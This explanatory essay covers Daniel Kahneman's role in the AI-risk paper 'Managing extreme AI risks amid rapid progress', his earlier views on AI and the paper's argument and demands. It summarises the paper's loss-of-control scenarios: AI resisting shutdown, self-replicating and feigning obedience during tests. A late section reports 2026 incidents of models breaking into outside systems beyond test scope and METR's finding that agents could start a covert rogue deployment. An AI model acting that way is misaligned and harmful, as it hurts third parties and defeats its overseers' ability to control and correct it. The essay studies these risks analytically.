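# Daniel Kahneman and the paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

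## Who Kahneman was and how his name came to be on the paper

Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) was an Israeli-American psychologist who studied how people judge and decide. He won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002. In October 2023, aged 89, he and 23 others, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published a short public warning titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. It argued that people might lose control of advanced AI systems, which could lead to human extinction, and asked governments for strict oversight. Kahneman died on 27 March 2024, before the revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May.

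Most of Kahneman's fame comes from his work with fellow psychologist Amos Tversky, which began in Jerusalem at the end of the 1960s. They found that people estimate probabilities using mental shortcuts, or heuristics. For example, people tend to judge how common a danger is by how easily cases come to mind, so they overestimate the dangers that make the news. These shortcuts usually work well enough, but their errors tend to go in the same direction, and psychologists call such errors biases. Kahneman and Tversky described these findings in *Science* in 1974, fifty years before the AI paper came out in the same journal.

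In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman popularized two labels for kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, and System 2 is slow and takes effort. In his best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, which is a System 1 answer. Working out the right answer, five cents, takes System 2. The labels describe ways of thinking and do not correspond to two parts of the brain.

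His last book, *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, was about a different kind of error: unwanted random variation in judgments that ought to agree. Kahneman and colleagues had asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same cases independently. The company's executives expected any two underwriters to differ by around 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. The standard statistical measure of total error, the average of the squared mistakes, equals bias squared plus noise squared, so a given amount of noise does as much damage as the same amount of bias. A fixed formula has none of this noise because it always gives the same answer for the same case. Kahneman came to the subject of AI through this comparison between people and formulas.

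Kahneman was not an AI researcher and did no technical work on AI safety. He knew a great deal about how people and institutions misjudge risks, but like most readers of the paper, he had to rely on AI researchers for estimates of how soon machines might outperform people at most mental work.

### From the October release to *Science*

The paper came out on 24 October 2023, according to the notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, CHAI's *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). The timing looks deliberate, because the British government opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park eight days later, on 1 November. The paper also went up on 26 October on arXiv, a server where scientists share work before peer review. It was seven pages long, including references.

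"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" was described by its authors as a "consensus paper", meaning that everyone on the author list accepts the text. The term doesn't imply that the whole field agrees. According to the abstract for the revised version, which JanB (2024) posted in *Paper in Science*, researchers have warned of extreme risks, but "there is a lack of consensus about how to manage them".

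A few terms show what kind of AI "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is about. A generalist AI system can do most kinds of mental work, unlike a program for a single task such as chess. An autonomous AI system pursues goals and acts in the world with little human direction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop autonomous AI systems. Frontier AI means the few most capable systems at a given time, and the paper calls for regulators to examine these most closely.

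Bengio and colleagues lightly revised the paper at least once before the large revision. The second version kept the original title and the same 24 names, and added, among other things, a call for research on methods to reduce bias in AI and to reflect the values of different populations. This revision may explain a small disagreement over the preprint's date. The Vector Institute, the Toronto research institute where Hinton is chief scientific adviser, dates the preprint to November 2023 in *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024).

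The large revision is the *Science* text, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. It appeared online on 20 May 2024, one day before a second AI safety summit opened in Seoul, and in print in the issue of 24 May, where it fills four pages. Two differences show before one reads a word of the argument. The title now has "extreme" in it, and the author list has grown to 25 with the addition of Trevor Darrell, a Berkeley specialist in computer vision. (Some announcements, JanB's among them, still gave the old list of 24.)

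The dates of this rewriting matter more than usual because Kahneman died in the middle of it, but the formal record does little to establish them. Oxford's repository entry for *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) lists the acceptance date as 9 September 2023. That must be a mistake, because even the first version had not been released by then, and the article cites work from 2024. The entry doesn't list a submission date.

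The references are better evidence of when the paper was rewritten. Bengio and colleagues give the dates on which they consulted many of the web pages they cite, and they consulted several of those in the *Science* text on 12 February 2024. The newest entries are two papers from April 2024 and a web page they consulted on 1 May. So the rewriting was probably under way by mid-February, and they were still working on at least the references on 1 May, less than three weeks before publication. Kahneman died between those two dates.

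### The company he was in

Of the 24 original authors, around eighteen work on AI itself. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to develop the neural networks that current AI is built on. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University has also won the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Gillian Hadfield, Lan Xue, Qiqi Gao and Ashwin Acharya study law, policy or governance. Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the author of *Sapiens*, are the only two from other fields.

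The publicity was slightly misleading about Kahneman's expertise. The University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, first describes the authors as "twenty-five of the world's leading AI scientists" and later, more carefully, as leading academic experts in AI and its governance. Neither description fits Kahneman. The list of notable co-authors at the end calls him a Nobel laureate and "the world's most-cited economist", which is odd because his training was entirely in psychology, although he did influence economics.

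The October text, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, lists Kahneman 22nd, with Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs as his affiliation. Only Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann, then at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, come after him, both marked with an asterisk for equal contribution. They were also the contacts for interviews when the *Science* text appeared, which suggests that they organised the project. If so, one of them may well have approached Kahneman, but that is a guess. There is no known public account, from him or anyone else, of who invited him or why he accepted.

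### What he contributed, and what he approved

The *Science* text has no statement of what each author contributed. At the end of their acknowledgments, Bengio and colleagues remember Kahneman as their co-author and praise his "remarkable contributions to this paper and to humanity's cumulative knowledge and wisdom". The tribute understandably leaves open whether he drafted passages, commented on a draft or simply read it and agreed.

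Some readers thought his name should not have been on the paper. The day after publication, Akash (2024) shared it on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI risk, in a post titled *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. One commenter objected that a dead man cannot consent to edits. The commenter allowed that the text may have been mostly finished when Kahneman saw it, but thought there was some chance it now contained claims he would not have endorsed.

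The most informative published account of Kahneman's part in the paper is the reply under *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. According to the commenter, the paper was nearly done when Kahneman died, and he had already agreed to the text as it stood after peer review but before the journal's editors had commented on it. The commenter gives no source, but this sort of detail would normally come from someone close to the project. If the account is right, Kahneman had approved everything of substance, peer review was over by the end of March 2024, and only the changes that followed the editors' comments were made after his death.

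That fits the dates in the references reasonably well. The two April papers were added to the references after he died, at least in the form cited. But Bengio, Hadfield and Russell helped write one of them, an article in *Science* on regulating advanced artificial agents. They would have known its contents long before April, so the late citation doesn't necessarily mean the argument changed late.

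A second comment seems to speak for the authors. It appears under the announcement that JanB (the user name suggests Jan Brauner) posted on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical research. The writer says that "we did look into the academic norms around this" and found that keeping Kahneman on the list was probably the standard choice. The writer adds, with an "if I remember right", that the other authors had no further round of approval for the final edits either. If that is correct, Kahneman had approved the same manuscript as his living colleagues, which is a good answer to the complaint about consent. His colleagues could still object to the edits afterward, though, and he could not.

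The first reader accepted most of this but drew a distinction that seems right, between authorship as doing the work and authorship as endorsing the result. The reader thought Kahneman was unlikely to have been a major contributor, took his name mainly as an endorsement, and would have liked a footnote saying that he died while the work was going on and might not have agreed with every line of the final version. The acknowledgments record his death but not which version he had approved.

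The October text is therefore better evidence of Kahneman's views than the *Science* text. It came out under his name five months before he died, and there is no sign that he ever distanced himself from it. The only evidence that he agreed to the *Science* text is an unnamed commenter's statement, which is plausible and fits the dates. The difference hardly matters for claims that appear in both versions, but some caution is in order when attributing to him claims that appear only in the later one.

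### The two earlier letters

Kahneman's signature would mean something different if he had been signing AI warnings throughout 2023. Two large ones had already appeared that year. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war.

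There is little evidence about whether Kahneman signed the March letter. An early news report, Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*, names Russell and Harari among the notable signatories and does not mention him. But the report names only a handful of people. The letter had about 1,100 signatures at the time and later passed 31,000, so his absence from the report does not show whether he signed.

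There is more evidence about whether Kahneman signed the May statement. He is not among the 50 names on the short list of signatories, nor among the first two hundred on the longer list from the Center for AI Safety. At least 14 of his 23 co-authors are, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The upper part of the list also includes people outside computer science, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, the latter of whom taught at Kahneman's own university, Princeton. A Nobel laureate who had signed would probably have appeared near them. The full list is much longer, so Kahneman may have signed in May, but it is more likely that he did not. If so, the October 2023 paper was a new step for him, while many of his co-authors were repeating in greater detail what they had already signed in the spring.

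## What the paper claims and what it asks for

The first half of the paper argues that AI progress could end in human extinction, and the second lists what governments, companies and funders should do to prevent it. Between October 2023 and May 2024, Bengio and colleagues added evidence and explanation but left the argument much as it was. They changed the demands more, mostly making them stricter.

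### From faster progress to extinction

Bengio and colleagues begin by stating as fact that there is "no fundamental reason" for AI progress to slow or stop at the human level. In support, they note that programs already outperform people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, and that AI systems can work faster than people, absorb more knowledge and run as millions of copies. They are more careful about timing, admitting that they do not know how long the missing abilities will take to develop. They ask readers to "take seriously the possibility" that generalist AI systems will outperform people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next", which means by the end of the 2030s.

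The paper's flat claim that AI faces no barrier at the human level is easy to accept, but it gives the forecast little support, since AI could still take a century to reach that level. The victories in narrow domains don't add much support either. IBM's Deep Blue, one of the paper's examples, beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess.

Better evidence about the pace came with the *Science* text, in which Bengio and colleagues added three growth rates. Spending on training the leading models triples every year. AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, and training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient, meaning that the same result takes 2.5 times less computing. The paper gives the three rates separately. Multiplying them together, which Bengio and colleagues do not do, gives a rough idea of how fast the effective computing behind a leading model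 would grow in a year:

3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5

At that rate it would grow about 110-fold in two years. The multiplication assumes that all the extra money goes to computing, that the three trends do not overlap, and that they continue. It also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast in every kind of AI, which is probably the weakest assumption, because the figure of 2.5 comes from research on computer vision and the paper is about generalist systems. The result also measures only what goes into a model, and ten times the effective computing does not make a system ten times as capable.

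Both texts point out that technology companies have enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In a note to the *Science* text, Bengio and colleagues give the example of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. If spending keeps tripling every year, it grows 100-fold in a little over four years and 1,000-fold in a little over six. Existing cash could therefore have sustained the trend from 2023 to somewhere between 2027 and 2029, well inside the period Bengio and colleagues ask readers to take seriously.

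The next claim is that developers may build a system that pursues goals they did not intend. The October text gives one fact in support, that "no one currently knows how to reliably align AI behavior with complex values". The conclusion is again only a possibility: even well-meaning developers "may inadvertently" build such systems, especially if they neglect safety testing to win a race.

In the *Science* text, Bengio and colleagues explain better how this could happen. Developers train a system by rewarding it, but the reward usually captures only part of what they want. If they reward a chatbot for answers that users rate highly, it can learn to flatter. Training data also never cover every situation, so a system can learn a goal that looks right during training and turns out to be wrong later. The paper cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent on a video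 game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far end. This part of the argument has solid experimental support, although the agent's mistake in this experiment was harmless.

An unintended goal becomes dangerous on a large scale only if people cannot correct the system. There is reason to expect a system to resist correction, because being switched off would make it less likely to achieve almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues write that a system could avoid being switched off by winning people's trust, acquiring money, influencing decision-makers, or copying itself across the world's servers as a computer worm does. They present all of these as possibilities. Their evidence is that worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection, and that AI is improving at hacking, deception and planning.

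People might also hand power to AI systems voluntarily. A company or an army that checks every AI decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may feel forced to drop the checks. This seems more likely than a system plotting to take power, since it requires only ordinary competition. But it leads less directly to disaster, because a system put in charge of something important may do the job well.

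The final step goes from loss of control to catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues write that people "may irreversibly lose control" of autonomous AI systems, that cybercrime, manipulation and other harms "could then escalate rapidly", and that this could end in a large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity". This is the least developed part of the argument. They mention that AI systems could use biological weapons in an open conflict, but they don't explain why the damage would lead to extinction rather than a disaster that most people survive. Marginalization, in which people are still alive but no longer decide much, follows more easily from the earlier steps, particularly if people have handed over the power themselves.

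In a policy supplement released with the October text, Bengio and colleagues write that forthcoming systems "will pose" risks that include rapid job displacement and large-scale cyber and biological threats. They are more tentative about loss of control, which they call "a genuine concern".

Neither text gives a probability for extinction or for any of the four steps toward it. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the probability of extinction at about 6 percent. Someone who gives each step a 10 percent chance would put it at 1 in 10,000. Both could accept the paper's wording, although the second might object to its urgency. We therefore can't tell from Kahneman's signature how likely he thought extinction was.

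The paper makes an argument about timing and cost instead of giving a probability. In the October text, Bengio and colleagues compare AI with climate change, which took decades to be acknowledged and confronted, and warn that for AI "decades could be too long". In the *Science* text, they add that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. That is plausible if the preparations are cheap, but some of the ones they propose are not.

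### The demands

Bengio and colleagues' most expensive demand is that large technology companies and public funders spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The money would go to problems that advances in AI capabilities are unlikely to solve. For instance, developers need ways to catch a system that produces false but convincing answers and to understand how a model reaches a decision. At present, they can mostly only test models by trial and error.

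To show how far there is to go, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" gives an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. The comparison with one-third is suggestive but loose, because publications don't measure budgets, companies do a lot of work they never publish, and "safety and ethical use" covers more than safety. The paper doesn't explain why the right share is a third rather than a fifth or a half. IDAIS (2023), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets, but on safety alone.

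Most of the other demands are for governments. In the October text, Bengio and colleagues call on regulators to protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and require developers to register their models and report incidents. Small, predictable models would escape "undue bureaucratic hurdles". Until the rules are ready, companies should make if-then commitments. A company might promise to keep a model off the market if tests show that it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Bengio and colleagues want these promises to be detailed and independent experts to examine them.

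The table compares the main demands in the two versions. The middle column lists those first published under Kahneman's name.

| Subject | October 2023 text | *Science* text |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | At least one-third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | The same |
| Outside access | Regulators examine advanced systems before deployment | Outside auditors also get extensive access from the start of development |
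| Proof of safety | No equivalent | Developers must make a safety case |
| Capability rules | Safety standards depend on what a model can do | Stricter requirements also take effect automatically at capability milestones |
| Tests | Dangerous abilities | Dangerous abilities and alignment |
| Liability | Developers and owners answer for harms they could have foreseen and prevented | The same, including foreseeable harm from powerful systems whose behaviour they cannot predict |
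| Power to stop | Governments can license development and pause it | Governments can license development, and halt both development and deployment |
| Company promises | If-then commitments | The same |

The biggest addition is the safety case, a structured argument in which a developer uses evidence to show that risk is within accepted limits. Bengio and colleagues take the idea from industries such as aviation and medical devices. One of their references is American guidance for makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream.

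The most important feature of a safety case is that the developer must show that a system is safe. An inconclusive test therefore holds the system back, whereas the developer could go ahead if a regulator had to show that it was dangerous. This rule could be much harsher than it looks, because Bengio and colleagues had written in October that if advanced autonomous systems existed today, "we would not know how to make them safe", nor how to test their safety properly. If that is right, no developer could make an honest safety case for such a system, and the requirement would amount to a ban until research caught up. Developers of weaker systems would meet it fairly easily.

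Capability milestones are meant to work despite disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Strict requirements take effect without new legislation if progress is rapid and stay dormant if it is slow. People with very different forecasts could therefore agree on the same law. But it is hard to know when a system has reached a milestone because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers discover some abilities only during training, or even well after deployment.

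The *Science* text also calls for better ways to test alignment. Tests for dangerous abilities show what a system can do, such as break into a computer network, while alignment tests are meant to show whether it would. Alignment is harder to test because a capable system might recognize the test and behave well only until it ends. The October text had already said that future systems might learn to "feign obedience", but it did not separately call for alignment tests.

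The change from "pause" to "halt" is small, because in both versions the measure lasts until adequate protections are ready. The more important change is probably that the later text extends the power to deployment, so that a government could also act against a system already in use. Neither version calls for an immediate stop, which makes the paper milder than the March 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause starting immediately.

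### The argument and the evidence from 2026

In October 2023, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress in AI "enables faster progress", citing assistants that helped with programming and data collection. The best test of this claim so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is improving them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

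METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied partly on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

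The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not be typical of real work. Outsiders cannot easily check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and its main estimate fits the paper's prediction.

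The October text also warned that the pace of progress "may surprise us again", and it surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

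All this supports the paper's claims about pace and leaves less time for safety research. It is not evidence that people will lose control of AI, let alone go extinct. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low.

There is now also evidence about unintended behaviour from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

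Anthropic attributes this only partly to the misconfiguration. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A separate case also suggests that misconfiguration is not the full explanation, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The institute asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

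These cases support the claim that a system can pursue a task in ways its developers did not intend, and this time there were real victims. They are weaker evidence about loss of control, because the models were working on exercises people had set them, and people were able to stop the tests afterward. Noticing the break-ins was harder than stopping the tests. One of the four break-ins took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, which is reassuring. But four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because Anthropic deliberately searched broadly and many of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

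The evidence closest to loss of control is in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June and examines the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a very small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without any human knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. This is a judgment about what the agents could have done. To cause extinction, they would also have to stay hidden or survive discovery, and then gain enough power to do far more harm than in any of the 2026 incidents.

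## What Kahneman had said about AI, and whether signing was a change of mind

Kahneman had been talking about AI in public for at least eight years when the paper came out, and he usually sounded more impressed than alarmed. He expected machines to surpass people at nearly everything and thought human performance was a low standard to beat. But he also called the prospect frightening more than once, so his signature is less surprising than his praise alone would suggest.

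### What he said, 2015 to 2023

In March 2015 the website Edge published *Death Is Optional* (Harari and Kahneman, 2015), a conversation in which Kahneman and his future co-author Harari discussed whether computers would leave most people without economic or military value. Kahneman said he had worried about this as a graduate student, more than 50 years earlier, and had wrongly thought the problem was immediate, when such things develop "very, very slowly". He still found Harari's scenario "frightening", mainly because of the unrest it might cause, since people without work "can still kill people".

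Two years later he was more interested in what AI could do. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (Leaf, 2017) describes a talk in which Kahneman said this impressed him because Go depends more on intuition than chess does. AI therefore seemed to be imitating System 1, which he thought much harder to program than the logical reasoning of System 2. He predicted that companies would soon have software to help them judge mergers.

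Kahneman made his fullest statement that September, at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference on the economics of AI. In the lightly edited text of his remarks, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019), he saw no "reason to set limits on what AI can do". He argued that the brain is a computer "made of meat" with no magic in it, so with enough data a machine should eventually be able to do whatever people do. He also said that AI was moving faster than people had expected. He thought robots would become wiser than people because they would take a broader view of a problem, and that many old people would rather be looked after by a friendly robot than by their children.

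In the same talk, Kahneman gave his strongest advice in favour of machines: "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible". His main evidence came from research in which a clinician makes many predictions and researchers build a simple equation to predict the clinician's judgments, not the outcomes. The equation predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does, because it adds no medical knowledge but removes the noise in the clinician's judgments. Kahneman thought a program could model anyone in this way by watching their choices, and would then choose better on their behalf.

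In May 2018 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson asked Kahneman whether human or algorithmic bias was the bigger risk. According to MIT IDE's *Where Humans Meet Machines* (2018), he answered that it was obviously human bias, "because you can trace and analyze algorithms". He said that if an accurate hiring program penalises women because the company does, the company has to change too. In another part of the interview, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Erik Brynjolfsson interviews Daniel Kahneman*, he predicted that home robots would gain emotional intelligence very quickly, because all of them learn whatever one learns.

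He was just as confident that November in *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He said it was "an illusion" that we will always need people to work alongside machines. For a while, teams of chess grandmasters and programs had beaten programs playing alone, but by 2018 adding a grandmaster no longer helped. People who override a well-tested program usually make its decisions worse, so he advised them to "leave it alone". An exception would be when a banker learns that a loan applicant has just been arrested for fraud. But he also said that even the most sophisticated programs did not understand what they were talking about. When Cowen asked whether he was optimistic about AI becoming more human-like, he replied that he was "optimistic on virtually nothing".

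Kahneman expressed his most mixed views on AI in a January 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He called deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, "marvelous" but limited, because it could not reason or represent cause and effect. He said general intelligence was still very far away, and he found the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2029, "off the wall". When Fridman asked whether the possibility of human-level or superhuman AI excited or scared him, he said it was fascinating and exciting but "also terrifying". He added that he would not be around to see it, and that predictions about it were "silly" because nobody knew what AI would look like in 30 years.

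These quotations come from a machine-made transcript with no speaker labels. A second transcript, Swell AI's *Transcript for Daniel Kahneman*, separates the speakers and attributes the remarks about terror and silly predictions to the guest. The comment on Kurzweil is a reply to a question from Fridman, so it is almost certainly Kahneman's too.

By May 2021 he sounded more worried about the consequences. In *Daniel Kahneman*, an interview for the *Observer*, Adams (2021) asked him about the dangers of using AI to replace human judgment. Kahneman mentioned "rather frightening scenarios" about leadership, questioning what human leaders would be for if an AI had far better business judgment than any executive. He expected "massive disruption", because technology was developing very rapidly, "possibly exponentially", while people are used to gradual change. He said AI was clearly going to win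 against human intelligence, and "It's not even close". (The text survives in a repost, but Futurism's *Not With a Whimper, But a "Duh"* quotes the same line from the original.) He said how people would adjust was a problem "for my children and grandchildren, not me".

Three months later he was a guest on a podcast from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Chartable (2021) dates the episode to 17 August. In CERN's *Fast and slow AI*, he said he found it difficult to imagine why humans should be essential to anything "in the domain of intelligence". He still had doubts about existing methods, and CERN Courier quotes him as saying that a purely predictive system with no notion of causality seemed "very severely limited" in its ability to simulate human thinking.

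In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kahneman suggested that within "a decade or two" AI might evaluate complicated business proposals at least as well as a chief executive. He expected a lot of resistance from executives. His comments appeared in Bloomberg Línea's *AI Will One Day Make Better Decisions than CEOs*. The English is a translation from Portuguese, so the exact words may not be his.

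He was more guarded in an undated podcast with Walker, *Daniel Kahneman*. They probably recorded it in early 2023, since he mentions unrest in Israel and a friend's forthcoming book. Forecasting the development of AI "makes very little sense", he told Walker, citing a Hebrew saying that prophecy was given to fools. He was fairly sure, though, that partnerships between a person and an AI of similar ability would not last, because the AI would soon be better. He declined to predict how humans would control AI, saying "I wouldn't venture to go there".

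The last known account of what Kahneman said about AI before the paper is secondhand. Pant (2023), in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman*, describes talking with him for several hours in early September 2023, about seven weeks before the paper's release. Kahneman admired the chess of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which sacrifices pieces in ways no grandmaster would consider. According to Pant, he also said that AI systems share the most common weakness of human thinking, relying on System 1 when a problem needs System 2. The account includes nothing from him about extinction or regulation, but Pant was mainly interested in intuition and leadership and may not have asked.

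### How this compares with the October text

Six years before the paper, Kahneman had already reached its position that AI progress need not stop at the human level. He also gave a better argument for it, because his point about the brain, if it is right, applies to every mental ability and not only to games and other narrow tasks. His complaints about deep learning do not contradict this, because they concern one method and not what machines can do in principle.

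He also agreed with the paper about the speed of AI progress. The pace surprised him in 2017, 2018 and 2020, when he called the move from AlphaGo to AlphaZero "bewildering", although he said progress might be about to slow down. The paper's warning that the pace may surprise us again is close to what he said in interviews.

The biggest difference is over timing. In January 2020 he thought general intelligence was very far off, and in October 2023 he signed a paper that treated it as a serious possibility that generalist systems would outperform people by the end of the 2030s. He had already moved some of the way by August 2022, when he spoke of "a decade or two", which meant between 2032 and 2042. That remark was only about evaluating business proposals, so it doesn't show that he expected generalist systems by then, but the task is difficult and he thought people entrusted it to their most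 experienced executives.

His low opinion of forecasting doesn't conflict much with signing, because a person can take a possibility seriously without predicting it. Someone who has no idea what AI will look like in 30 years can't rule out that it will be dangerous. He also didn't follow his own advice very strictly. In the *Observer* interview he said that he had learned never to make forecasts and, in the same answer, that AI was going to win.

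Kahneman's recorded remarks about the dangers of AI have less in common with the paper than the word "frightening" suggests. He worried about people losing their work, their authority and perhaps their patience with one another. In all of these scenarios, the AI does its job well and the trouble comes from how people react. The paper's October text is mainly about loss of control. In his recorded remarks, Kahneman never discussed AI with goals of its own or mentioned extinction. He came closest when he used the word "terrifying", without giving a reason, and when he refused to predict how people would control AI. He did tell the *Observer* that AI's mistakes can look "almost evil" to people, but he was explaining why people distrust machines.

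An equation that imitates a clinician can't want anything, and its purpose comes from the people who built it. Kahneman seems to have assumed that more powerful programs would serve their users in the same way, choosing what a person would choose if the person were less noisy. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says that no one knows how to ensure this. Kahneman also claimed that one can trace an algorithm, which is true of a short equation but not yet of a large neural network. By 2020 he did call AI's inability to explain itself a "major, major difficulty", but his concern was that people would not trust it. He agreed with Fridman that an explanation mainly had to be convincing, whereas the oversight that Bengio and colleagues want would also require it to be true.

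He had also said nothing about what governments should do about AI. His advice was for organisations, and some of it partly conflicts with the paper. Bengio and colleagues fear that competition will push companies to stop checking AI decisions, while Kahneman had told Cowen that people who step in usually do harm. But he had also told Cowen that a machine should be validated before anyone uses it, and Bengio and colleagues want much the same on a larger scale. He could have kept recommending simple formulas, which the proposals in the October text would largely leave alone, and still wanted governments to license the most powerful systems.

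### Conversion, continuity or deference

The simplest explanation is that Kahneman became alarmed at some point before October 2023 and dropped his earlier enthusiasm. The timing fits, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and they could do some of what he had told Fridman would impress him in conversation, such as making jokes and inventing metaphors. He also told Walker that he was known for changing his mind and that his collaborators complained about it.

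But he added that he changed his mind about small things, and that he had held some of his views since he was 17 or 18. He had told Fridman that people "just don't change their mind about anything that matters". More importantly, he had never said that advanced AI would be safe, so he had no stated belief in its safety to give up. He had probably begun to expect powerful AI sooner even before ChatGPT, and Pant's account from September 2023 contains no sign of new alarm. He plausibly changed his mind about when powerful AI would arrive, but there isn't much evidence that he changed it about anything else.

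It is more convincing to see the signing as consistent with Kahneman's earlier views. On this reading, he had long expected AI to surpass people, had noticed that advances kept coming sooner than expected, and had called the result frightening in 2015, terrifying in 2020 and frightening again in 2021. He also thought that society would adapt too slowly. In 2015 he described to Harari a gap between rapid technological change and rigid social arrangements, which is close to the paper's claim that governments are not keeping up.

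His conversation with Walker suggests how he could distrust forecasts and still support precautions. Walker asked him about the writer Nassim Taleb, who argues that people underestimate rare, extreme events. Kahneman agreed that nobody can estimate the probabilities of such events, but said that the probability multiplied by the consequences can still be huge. By the same reasoning, a person could think the chance of an AI disaster is unknowable and want strict oversight for that reason. Kahneman didn't apply the argument to AI in that conversation.

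Kahneman's earlier views explain why he would have found much of the paper believable, but not why he accepted its account of loss of control and extinction. He held those views for years without asking anyone to do anything about AI, and left the problem to his grandchildren. When he did draw a practical lesson from the superiority of machines, it was usually that they should make more decisions. Someone who fears mass unemployment might want better welfare or retraining without wanting governments to have the power to pause AI development.

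Deference would explain that, since Kahneman had described relying on people he trusted for beliefs outside his own field. He told Fridman that people hold their opinions "because we trust some people" and don't trust others, not because they know why they hold them. He thought, for example, that Americans would take climate change much more seriously if some religious leaders called it a major threat to humanity. In the *Observer* interview, he said that he believed in climate change but had "no idea about it really", and that he believed in the institutions and methods of the people who told him about it. Mind Matters (2021) quotes the same passage from the interview.

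He also knew some of the researchers he would have been trusting, and their standing gave him good reason to listen if they told him that AI might escape human control. *Panels and Podcasts*, a list of appearances by the computer scientist Francesca Rossi, puts Kahneman on a panel at a large AI conference in 2020 with Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. NeurIPS's *Panel #1* lists him with Bengio again at a workshop that year.

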